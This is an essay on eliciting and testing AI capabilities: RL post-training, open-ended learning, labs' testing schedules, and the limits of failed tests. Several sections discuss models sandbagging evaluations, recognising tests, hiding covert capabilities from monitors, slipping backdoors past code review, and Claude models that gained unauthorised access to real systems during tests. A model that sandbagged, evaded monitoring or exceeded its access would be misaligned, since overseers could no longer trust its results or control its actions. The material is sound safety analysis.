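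If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.1, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

| Chance of a correct answer before RL | Chance after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% |

A tester who makes 100 attempts would probably see only failures in all three cases. After training, one of these skills is reliable, while another is still practically absent. Sudden jumps in performance during RL may come from this arithmetic, without the model learning to do anything new.

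Li and Liu define a model's *accessible support* as the behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Under this definition, RL elicits a capability if it makes behaviour already in the set more likely, and creates one if it adds new behaviour to the set. It would make little sense to call a capability new only if its probability had been zero, because a language model gives every possible text some probability.

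They describe behaviour that the model produces under ordinary sampling as lying in a basin, behaviour that appears only after many attempts as lying in a tail, and behaviour that requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps as lying behind a barrier. Yue and colleagues studied mostly problems of the first two kinds. When the behaviour lies behind a barrier, complete attempts almost never succeed, so the developer has to change how the model finds solutions, for example by giving it tools, searching over partial solutions or rewarding intermediate progress.

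*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows that the effect of RL can depend heavily on the reward. Qwen3-1.7B produced a target sequence about 0.5% of the time, and RL that rewarded only a complete match did not raise this rate. Also rewarding partial progress raised it to nearly 50%. A tester with a few hundred attempts could have seen this behaviour before training, but could not have used pass@k to predict which training run would make it common.

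The free-energy account has limits. Li and Liu offer no single way to measure accessible support, and what counts as accessible depends on how many attempts a developer can run. A large AI company could easily reach a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 attempts, but a student with one computer could not. The formula also assumes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Yue and colleagues left this penalty out of their main comparison of RL methods, and Yuan and colleagues set it to zero. Without it, RL is limited mainly by which successes the model happens to produce during training.

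Repeated RL can also widen the range of tasks a model can complete in a practical number of attempts, even if each round only reinforces existing behaviour. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right half the time. It completes a ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough for RL to work, but a twenty-step task only about once in a million. If RL on the ten-step task raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will complete the twenty-step task about 12% of the time without having trained on it. This fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model trained on problems with at most two functions and improved on problems with five.

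Sampling only the full, dangerous version of a task from a base model could therefore miss a capability that a few rounds of RL would bring out. Testing shorter versions of the same task gives earlier warning, but it won't show which long versions the model will master, because structure matters as well as length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and found that they learned to split the work evenly between sub-tasks before they learned long, lopsided sequences. Some of the lopsided ones stayed unreliable even though they were no deeper than others the models had mastered.

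Whether RL teaches new abilities is still debated (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, October 2026). If a base model succeeds at a task when sampled many times, that is good evidence that RL could make the skill reliable, but a failure is only weak evidence about what the model could do after much more training.

### Open-ended training in simulated worlds

In these studies, researchers chose a task before training, so they knew what to test. In open-ended reinforcement learning, the developer may not know which skills to look for. Researchers first encountered this problem in simulated worlds, and later in language models.

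In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point when all of them were hidden and lost one when any was visible to the seekers, who earned the opposite. Agents were also penalized for leaving the play area, but they received no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

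After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the area. Baker and colleagues expected the progress to stop there. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers began to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, grip it, and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and the box moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

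Watching the agents play revealed this exploit, but summary statistics would have been a poor way to detect it. Box movement during the main part of the game rose only slightly when the seekers learned to ride boxes. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had found a defence, probably because small teams didn't have time to lock every box. A new skill may therefore barely show up in the reward that training optimises.

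Baker and colleagues recognised that watching agents would become impractical as environments grew, and proposed transfer tests instead. They took agents trained on hide-and-seek and trained them further on tasks that isolate skills such as navigation, construction and remembering objects that are out of sight. They then compared how fast these agents learned with how fast untrained agents and agents trained with a reward for exploring did. On several tests, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or ended up better, though not drastically. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were entangled and hard to reuse.

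A transfer test resembles the fine-tuning tests for language models and has the same main weakness, that someone must think of a skill before testing for it. Baker and colleagues' suite covered skills they believed their agents might eventually learn, but nobody had expected the agents to ride boxes.

### Scoring an agent on thousands of tasks

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tried to measure breadth of capability directly. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, they built XLand, a family of three-dimensional games. Goals combine simple conditions from a set of about 200, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. A goal can have up to three alternative ways to win, each made of three conditions, which gives more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. The agent sees its own goal at the start and has to work out how to achieve it.

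Stooke and colleagues reserved 1,678 combinations of world and game for testing. Each agent played every combination with seven different sets of other players, making 11,746 tasks in total. The researchers sampled evenly across levels of competition, balance between the players and complexity of the goals, because a random sample from all of XLand might have consisted mostly of similar games.

Raw scores aren't comparable across games, since a good player may earn hundreds of points in one and very few in another. To turn thousands of results into a useful measure of skill, Stooke and colleagues divided an agent's score in each game by an estimate of the best obtainable score, based on the strongest mixture of agents they had trained so far. This estimate rises as agents improve, so a score of 1 means matching the best known play, which may be far from perfect.

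An average of these scores can still hide failures. Suppose agent A scores 1 in four of ten games and 0 in the other six, while agent B scores 0.3 in all ten. A has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but B is more generally capable. Stooke and colleagues instead sort each agent's scores from worst to best and record every percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every percentile and strictly better at one or more. B ranks above A under this rule because A scores 0 at every percentile up to the median. The rule may not rank two agents with different strengths.

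The agent was trained on 700,000 games. It scored at least some reward in every test task that a person could solve, though an agent can score some reward without playing well. It could also play hide-and-seek and capture the flag without training on either. About 30 minutes of further training on a new game often improved its results greatly, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. The test scores therefore understated what the agent could quickly learn to do.

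Percentile scores suit a developer who wants broad competence, but they are much less useful for finding dangerous capabilities because they leave out the better half of an agent's results. An agent that suddenly became very good at one kind of game might have the same 51 numbers as before. Someone looking for danger would want to see the tasks where a new model most exceeds the old one.

### Tasks that the training process generates

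The XLand agents learned little from a fixed mixture of games. Stooke and colleagues had to keep generating tasks to match the agents' current ability, and each new generation of agents learned from the last. In hide-and-seek, every new strategy by one team gave the other a new problem to solve. Both methods keep training near the limit of the agents' ability without a person choosing each task.

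Developers can do something similar for language models. *Composition-RL* (2026) automatically joins existing mathematics problems so that a model needs the answer to one before it can solve the next. The final answer remains easy to check, as RL requires. After RL on pairs of problems, models were much better at chains of three:

| Model size (parameters) | RL on the original problems | RL on joined pairs |
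|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These scores are averages over eight attempts, so the original models might have solved the same chains with many more attempts. But the results extend the pattern Yuan and colleagues found with strings to larger models and more realistic problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that RL on combined tasks improves the separate skills, while RL on separate skills transfers less well to combinations. Developers therefore have a good reason to train on combinations, which no tester could list in full.

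Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the selection as the model improves. The developer would keep the problems that the model fails on its first attempt but solves in many, train on them, and then test the remaining problems again. The model would now be able to solve some that it could not solve before. Records of this process would show a tester which tasks had just become possible. However, they would cover only the kinds of task that the generator produces, and not skills that transfer to other kinds, as the skill with strings did to Countdown.

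### Exploring without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) mathematically formalizes learning before anyone has chosen a purpose. An agent first explores an unknown environment without any reward. Someone then specifies a reward, and the agent must work out how to earn it using only the data it has already collected.

The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. In the exploration phase, the algorithm takes each state in turn as a temporary goal and learns strategies for reaching it. It then follows a random mixture of these strategies and records what happens. It uses these records to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. An ordinary planning method can then use the estimates to find a good course of action for any reward given later.

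The guarantee is strong. With high probability, the same data are enough to come within ε of the best possible total reward, for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses them after seeing earlier results. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed is about

S · A · H² / ε² if the reward is known in advance

S² · A · H² / ε² at the very least if it could be anything

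For small ε, the algorithm by Jin and colleagues needs about S² · A · H⁵ / ε² episodes. According to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024), later work reduced H⁵ to H³. The extra factor of S remains because the purpose is not known in advance. With S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions, H = 20 steps and ε = 1, the formulas give 4 million episodes for a known reward and 4 billion for an arbitrary one.

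In a simple setting at least, preparing for a long list of possible uses takes far less exploration than preparing for every imaginable use. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a result for a setting with only N possible rewards, in which the exploration needed grows with S · log N instead of S², where S is the number of states. For 1,000 rewards, the natural logarithm of N is about 7.

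None of these numbers apply to a large language model. The guarantee requires a table small enough for the agent to visit every state it is reasonably likely to reach. For a language model, the state is everything written so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, so no training run could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Language models have to generalise from texts they have seen to ones they haven't, and the theorem for the table doesn't guarantee how well they will do so.

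Researchers have extended reward-free exploration to environments with too many states to list in a table, where the agent estimates values from features that many states share. The guarantees then depend on assumptions about how those features relate to the environment, which are hard to check for a model with billions of parameters. Jin and colleagues can ignore states that any strategy would reach very rarely, if at all, because the reward at each step is never above 1 and such states barely affect the total. A tester looking for dangerous capabilities can't ignore a rare outcome that could cause enormous harm.

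## When labs test, and what a failed test shows

A model's capabilities change throughout training, and people keep finding better ways to use it afterwards, so the result of a capability test depends on when someone runs it. A developer can test a model during training, before staff start using it, before release, and again after release as elicitation improves.

### Four opportunities to test

The developer can test saved checkpoints during training. This leaves the most time to react, but a checkpoint may be much weaker than the finished model. Outside testers often see only an early version. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but the observations METR (2026) published that day date from 23 September. Another METR report lists the tested snapshot as "Model 3 Early".

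Testing before internal use matters because staff may give a new model access to company code and computers long before any customer sees it. Some models never reach customers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Model 2 as more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and says Anthropic staff were using it heavily to write software and generate training data. A company that tested only before release would have had no reason to test Model 2. Anthropic held its first review before internal deployment for Mythos Preview, and by August its *Risk Report* (2026) had a section on the review process.

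Tests before release are usually the most thorough, but the launch date limits how long they can take. After release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can test it again whenever prompts, tools or fine-tuning methods improve, and can add restrictions if the results are worrying. A developer that has published the weights can repeat the tests too, but it can no longer restrict the model.

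### What the rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, relies on regular Risk Reports and sets rules for their timing, redactions and external review. According to SiliconANGLE, a new report comes out every three to six months. The August report describes the company's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, so an unreleased model is assessed even if no launch is planned. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of management, has been able to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

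Earlier rules tied testing to the growth of the model. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version sets alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. If a model reaches that level, the company reviews the case for the model's safety before an external launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also applies to large-scale internal use.

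The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to frontier models that the company plans to release. It also applies to agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them, and to existing models when the conditions of their use change significantly.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as an increase in training compute or in the number of users. They carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and with some exceptions they update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. The code also requires testers to try about as hard to elicit a capability as a realistic attacker would, and to reduce the risk that the model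 deceives them.

Under all four sets of rules, the developer chooses most of the trigger points and tests. The rules work best if the developer decides in advance which results would change its plans. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's decisions about thresholds still come down to general impressions. In one test of Mythos 5.2, expert teams used the model on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach Anthropic's second threshold for biological weapons, but points out that nobody outside the company knows what score would have met it.

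### From a low score to a bound on risk

After a low score, a developer would like to conclude that the model can't do much harm. Josh Clymer set out in 2025 what this conclusion requires, in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. (Redwood Research is an AI safety research organisation.) Clymer defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper limit on how badly things could go in a particular deployment. It takes four steps:

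1. Choose a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model adds to a company's code each month.
2. Build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or includes easier parts of it. For backdoors, this might be a set of programming problems in which the model tries to slip one past the monitoring.
3. Elicit the best performance the model could reach on the proxy task.
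4. Extrapolate from that performance to a limit on the original measure.

Suppose the monitoring misses 2 of 1,000 staged backdoors, and the model will make 10,000 changes to the company's code each month. Even if the model tried to put a backdoor in every change, only about 20 would get through each month. This estimate assumes that the real changes are no harder to monitor than the staged ones and that the model tried its best in the test.

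The third step can serve two purposes, which Clymer calls human-bounding and generalisation-bounding elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates an upper limit on what people could get the model to do, for example by giving it better tools or fine-tuning it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates an upper limit on what the model might do by itself when it receives real inputs instead of test inputs.

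To assess the risk of people misusing the model, a team of testers stands in for the attackers, and the developer has to show that the team is at least as capable as real attackers. A hundred full-time contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to use the model. If someone publishes a better scaffold, the testers can use it too.

However, no team can reproduce what the whole machine-learning community does over several years. Clymer suggests that developers either forecast the improvements or repeat the evaluation as methods change. Repeating it works only if the weights stay secure, because otherwise the developer can't respond to a bad result.

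### Why the model's own behaviour is harder to bound

Comparing the skills of testers and attackers doesn't help with the second purpose. The model may have held back during the test, or something in deployment may bring out behaviour that the test didn't. Developers usually respond by testing a helpful-only model, and Clymer breaks the case for this into three premises:

- The developer has listed the plausible reasons why the model might underperform.
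- Helpful-only training removes most of them.
- The rest are unlikely.

The second premise is reasonable for a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance would show up in many training tasks and training could correct it. But if a model sandbagged only on the few most important tests, the behavior would not appear during helpful-only training, so the training could not correct it. The developer would then have to rely on the third premise.

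In 2025, Clymer thought that models were not yet capable of such targeted sandbagging. A developer could argue this, Clymer wrote, with evidence that the model cannot come up with sandbagging strategies, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. If a model held back on only a few tasks, the low scores would stand out, and if it held back on many, ordinary training would probably remove the habit.

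Some of this evidence has become weaker. Mythos Preview's security skills were months ahead of the earlier trend, so that trend is a poor guide to whether a score is suspiciously low. Models have also become better at telling when someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measurement from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, signs inside the model suggested that it took the situation for a test and that this affected something it did, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

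These audits measure propensity, and a model can recognise a test without sandbagging on it. But a model has to recognise a test to sandbag selectively, so the rise in test awareness removes one reason for confidence. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, outsiders can't correct the results for it.

If the developer can't rule out sandbagging, it can fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill. This works only under three conditions, each of which can fail. The training tasks must bring out the same underperformance as the test, the training must penalise that underperformance, and the penalty must remove it.

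Suppose the developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five of them. If a model holds back only when the task is to collude with another model, training will reveal this only if that task is among the five. Adding near-copies of the test tasks to the training set would help, but it might also teach the model the skill being tested. The model may also detect that it did not write the demonstrations, imitate them during training, and hold back again when it writes its own answers.

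Training penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations or grades reflect good work. Training on human demonstrations may not bring out a model's best performance, even where people are more skilled overall. Clymer notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to work like a person might do worse.

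Finally, training may not remove the behaviour it penalises. Good demonstrations are expensive, so developers may have too few of them. If a model holds back only very rarely, training penalises it so little that the habit may survive. Clymer also describes a possible future model that learns over a month of work by updating an internal memory. Developers might be unable to train over such long periods, so they could not use training to bring out this skill.

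Researchers have tested some of these premises on password-locked models and models made to sandbag, with fairly encouraging results for fine-tuning. In all of these experiments, however, they had built in the underperformance and already knew how well the model could do. Clymer points out that such experiments can't cover a capability nobody has managed to bring out, because there is no known level of performance to recover.

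### What a run of failures proves

Even if every premise holds, there is a limit to what a finite number of failures can prove. The chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, as for a search that finds nothing, and setting it to 5% gives the highest success rate p that the failures leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) | Successes this allows in a million attempts |
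|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer that sees 300 failures and no successes can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. A skill that works 1% of the time would still produce about 10,000 successes in a million attempts. That rate may be acceptable for a skill that is only dangerous when reliable, but not for one where a single success could be catastrophic.

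The 95% describes how often the method works, and doesn't mean there is a 95% chance the rate is below 1%. If a developer tests 20 dangerous skills with 300 attempts each, and the model succeeds at each skill 1% of the time, the developer should expect to see no successes on about one of the 20.

The bound also applies only to the set-up tested, which is one version of the model with a particular prompt, tools, token budget and safeguards. No model has finished AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a model failed it 300 times with a limit of 10 million, the result would be an accurate measurement of that set-up, but no evidence that the model would fail with 100 million.

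Running one prompt 300 times gives a bound on the success rate of that prompt alone, while running 300 different prompts gives a bound on the average over all prompts of that kind. That average can hide a rare prompt that always works. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always works and the others never do. A tester who tries 300 different prompts then has a 74% chance of seeing no success. The chance would be the same if every prompt worked 0.1% of the time, but an attacker would be much better off in the first case, because anyone who found the working prompt could reuse it and share it.

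### Forecasting rare behaviour from failed attempts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from failures by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour. Many prompts that seem not to work have a small elicitation probability above zero, and the largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of prompts.

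Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is roughly what a tester should expect from the best of n prompts. Jones and colleagues found that

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants for a particular model and behaviour. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which turns this relationship into a straight line against log n. Then they fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

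In a made-up example, the best of 100 prompts works once in 100 million attempts, and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The exponent of the success rate has halved, from −8 to −4, and under this law it halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the best one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
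| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing, but according to the forecast, a much larger group of users would probably find a prompt that works fairly often.

Measuring such tiny probabilities by sampling would take millions of samples, so Jones and colleagues mostly used the model's token probabilities to calculate, in a single pass, the chance that it would write one specific harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a helpful-only model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

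The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

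The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Attackers who learn from each failure, or who use a new kind of prompt, break this assumption. Fitting the line to only ten scores also makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts were in the test.

The method would be hard to apply to a long task such as building an exploit, because no single sentence counts as success and each attempt is expensive. Testers could measure how far each attempt gets instead, but nobody has shown that partial progress follows the same law.

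### When the hardest tasks are too easy

Testers can set an upper limit on a capability only if they have tasks the model fails, and METR ran short of these when it tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

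In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some involving research, which it had chosen to get an upper limit quickly. The model generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that METR had never seen a public model solve. METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks and would need to build harder ones.

However, the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement went beyond the 38 tasks, relying partly on the trend of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

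Later assessments relied even more on the developer. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) worked mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff, and supplemented these with its own tests, run over ten business days. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks, also over ten business days, and asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR said its work was not meant to check whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

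In its November assessment, METR found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

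Using the developer's information is sensible because staff who have worked with a model for weeks know things that a ten-day test can't reveal. But outsiders can't check that information. METR had much better access for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it said much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

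The uncertainty matters because the models are close to a threshold. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic would start to worry if AI doubled the pace of its research, and that in August the company believed this had not happened. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times, and disputes the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

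Harder tasks would help only for a while, because skilled people need time to build and try out each new set, and the models keep improving in the meantime. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Whether models could hide what they can do

Anthropic's August Risk Report addresses whether a model might behave worse in deployment than in tests, the question Clymer found hardest. It first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on to evaluate and control a model, for example by planning or acting without leaving evidence that its monitoring would detect.

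Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim. Anthropic says that severe misbehaviour across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, partly because it hasn't seen any in these or earlier models. That reasoning is only as good as the monitoring. If there was a 10% chance of hidden misbehaviour before anyone looked, how much a clean result lowers that chance depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch it.

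| Chance that monitoring would catch the misbehaviour | Remaining chance that it exists |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

A test that finds nothing is strong evidence of safety if models are bad at hiding, but it barely changes the estimate if they are good at it.

Besides observing its models, Anthropic has deliberately trained some to misbehave broadly, and their behaviour was not subtle. It also tests its models for evasive abilities, including how well they can control what appears in their written reasoning. But a model could hold back on these tests too, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so on its own. Anthropic acknowledges some of this uncertainty, listing among its limitations the possibilities that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes, that relevant capabilities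 will change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

A series of security incidents shows that monitoring can fail even when a model hides nothing. In tests built by an outside partner, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

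Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It is much more reassuring than the earlier search, although a model that can conceal its actions would be harder to find this way. Because of the incidents, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

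METR staff also reviewed this part of the Risk Report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. A review like this can find gaps in the reasoning, but the reviewers had no independent way to check how often the monitoring fails. A developer would get better evidence by planting misbehaviour in a test without telling the monitoring team, then counting how much of it the team catches.

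### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing models they had not yet released, each had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that keeps internet traffic secure. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies say that the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rely on different mathematics.

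Both companies had already told the US government. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they tested their models' cryptographic skills before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to act. Testing after release would also have shown what the models can do, but it would have left defenders much less time. The companies can't control how much time defenders have, because other laboratories may be able to find the same weaknesses.

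Confidence in cryptography also rests on failed tests. As the companies note, most systems in use have no mathematical proof of security, so people trust the ones that have survived repeated attempts to break them. Years of failed attempts by skilled people were good evidence about what people could do with existing methods, but weaker evidence about what researchers could do with a new kind of tool. The companies are now adding safeguards against attacks on cryptography to the models their own staff use, as well as to the ones they sell.

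## Whether general-purpose learning is harder to oversee

Overseeing a system means testing what it can do and how it behaves, and correcting it when something is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI had to guess that cryptography was worth testing. The maker of a single-purpose tool rarely has to make such a guess, which suggests that general-purpose learning is harder to oversee.

A fair comparison has to hold capability fixed, because today's general-purpose models are also the most capable and most widely used, and would need close oversight however developers had trained them. It is more informative to compare a general model with a collection of specialised systems that can together do all the same tasks than with a single program that matches it at one task, such as chess. The general model would need more testing than the chess program simply because it can do more. With the collection, both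 sides have the same capabilities to check, so any remaining difference comes from the training.

A difficulty is inherent if it would remain no matter how many tests, testers and days the developer had. Otherwise, it only reflects a shortage of testing.

### No specification to test against

A general model has no passing standard like the error limit set for a program that reads chest X-rays, and its skills combine in too many ways for anyone to list its uses, so a developer could test it for years without knowing whether it had passed.

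Testers can reduce this problem in two ways. First, because abilities are correlated, a modest number of results gives some evidence about many untested tasks. Second, testers can start from harms instead of uses by naming an outcome to prevent, working out the steps that lead to it, and testing whether the model helps with those steps. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss when it asked whether the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. This gives testers a standard of failure without a list of uses, and the standard applies whether the novice poses as a student, a novelist or a vaccine researcher.

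Neither method is complete. Correlations can fail for the skills that worry developers, as the gap in exploits between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 showed. A list of harms includes only the harms its writers thought of.

A specification also gives less assurance than it seems to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of the disease. It could do well on X-rays from the same hospitals and still be useless elsewhere. Testing it on images from a new hospital would expose the fault.

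So for both kinds of system, the lack of a specification mostly means there are too few tests. More tests for known harms won't reveal harm that nobody has thought of, though, and a general model could cause such harm in far more ways than an X-ray program could. A collection of specialised systems could also cause it in more ways than a single one, but each system could only go wrong within its own area unless someone connected it to the others.

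### Useful and dangerous skills with the same foundations

If useful and dangerous skills come from the same abilities, as patching and exploiting vulnerabilities did in Mythos Preview, a developer can't train one without the other, and removing the dangerous skill damages the useful one.

Specialised systems can also have this problem. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a program that the researchers' company used to design drug molecules. The program normally penalised candidates that were likely to be toxic. When the researchers made it reward toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The program had a single stated task, so the danger came from the chemistry that drugs and poisons share rather than from the program's breadth.

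Developers can still separate some skills by filtering the pretraining data, which worked fairly well for biology but would be awkward for security. They can also separate users, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Access to a general-purpose model is harder to limit than access to a specialized one. The seller of a dedicated exploit-building tool can vet every customer, but a general model receives requests for recipes and exploits through the same text box, so its developer has to separate the dangerous requests from the harmless ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of ten million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 1,000 is dangerous.

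Better filters and identity checks would reduce that problem, but patching a flaw would still require much the same knowledge as exploiting it. This is true of security work whichever kind of system does it.

### Generalisation that designers do not direct

Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) distinguishes two ways of building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers train a system on each task they want it to do. In the generalisation-based approach, the system handles new tasks with little or no training on them, by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. The task-based approach lets developers measure and reward performance on the actual task, but with the generalisation-based approach, the behaviour that matters may be something they never rewarded or even observed.

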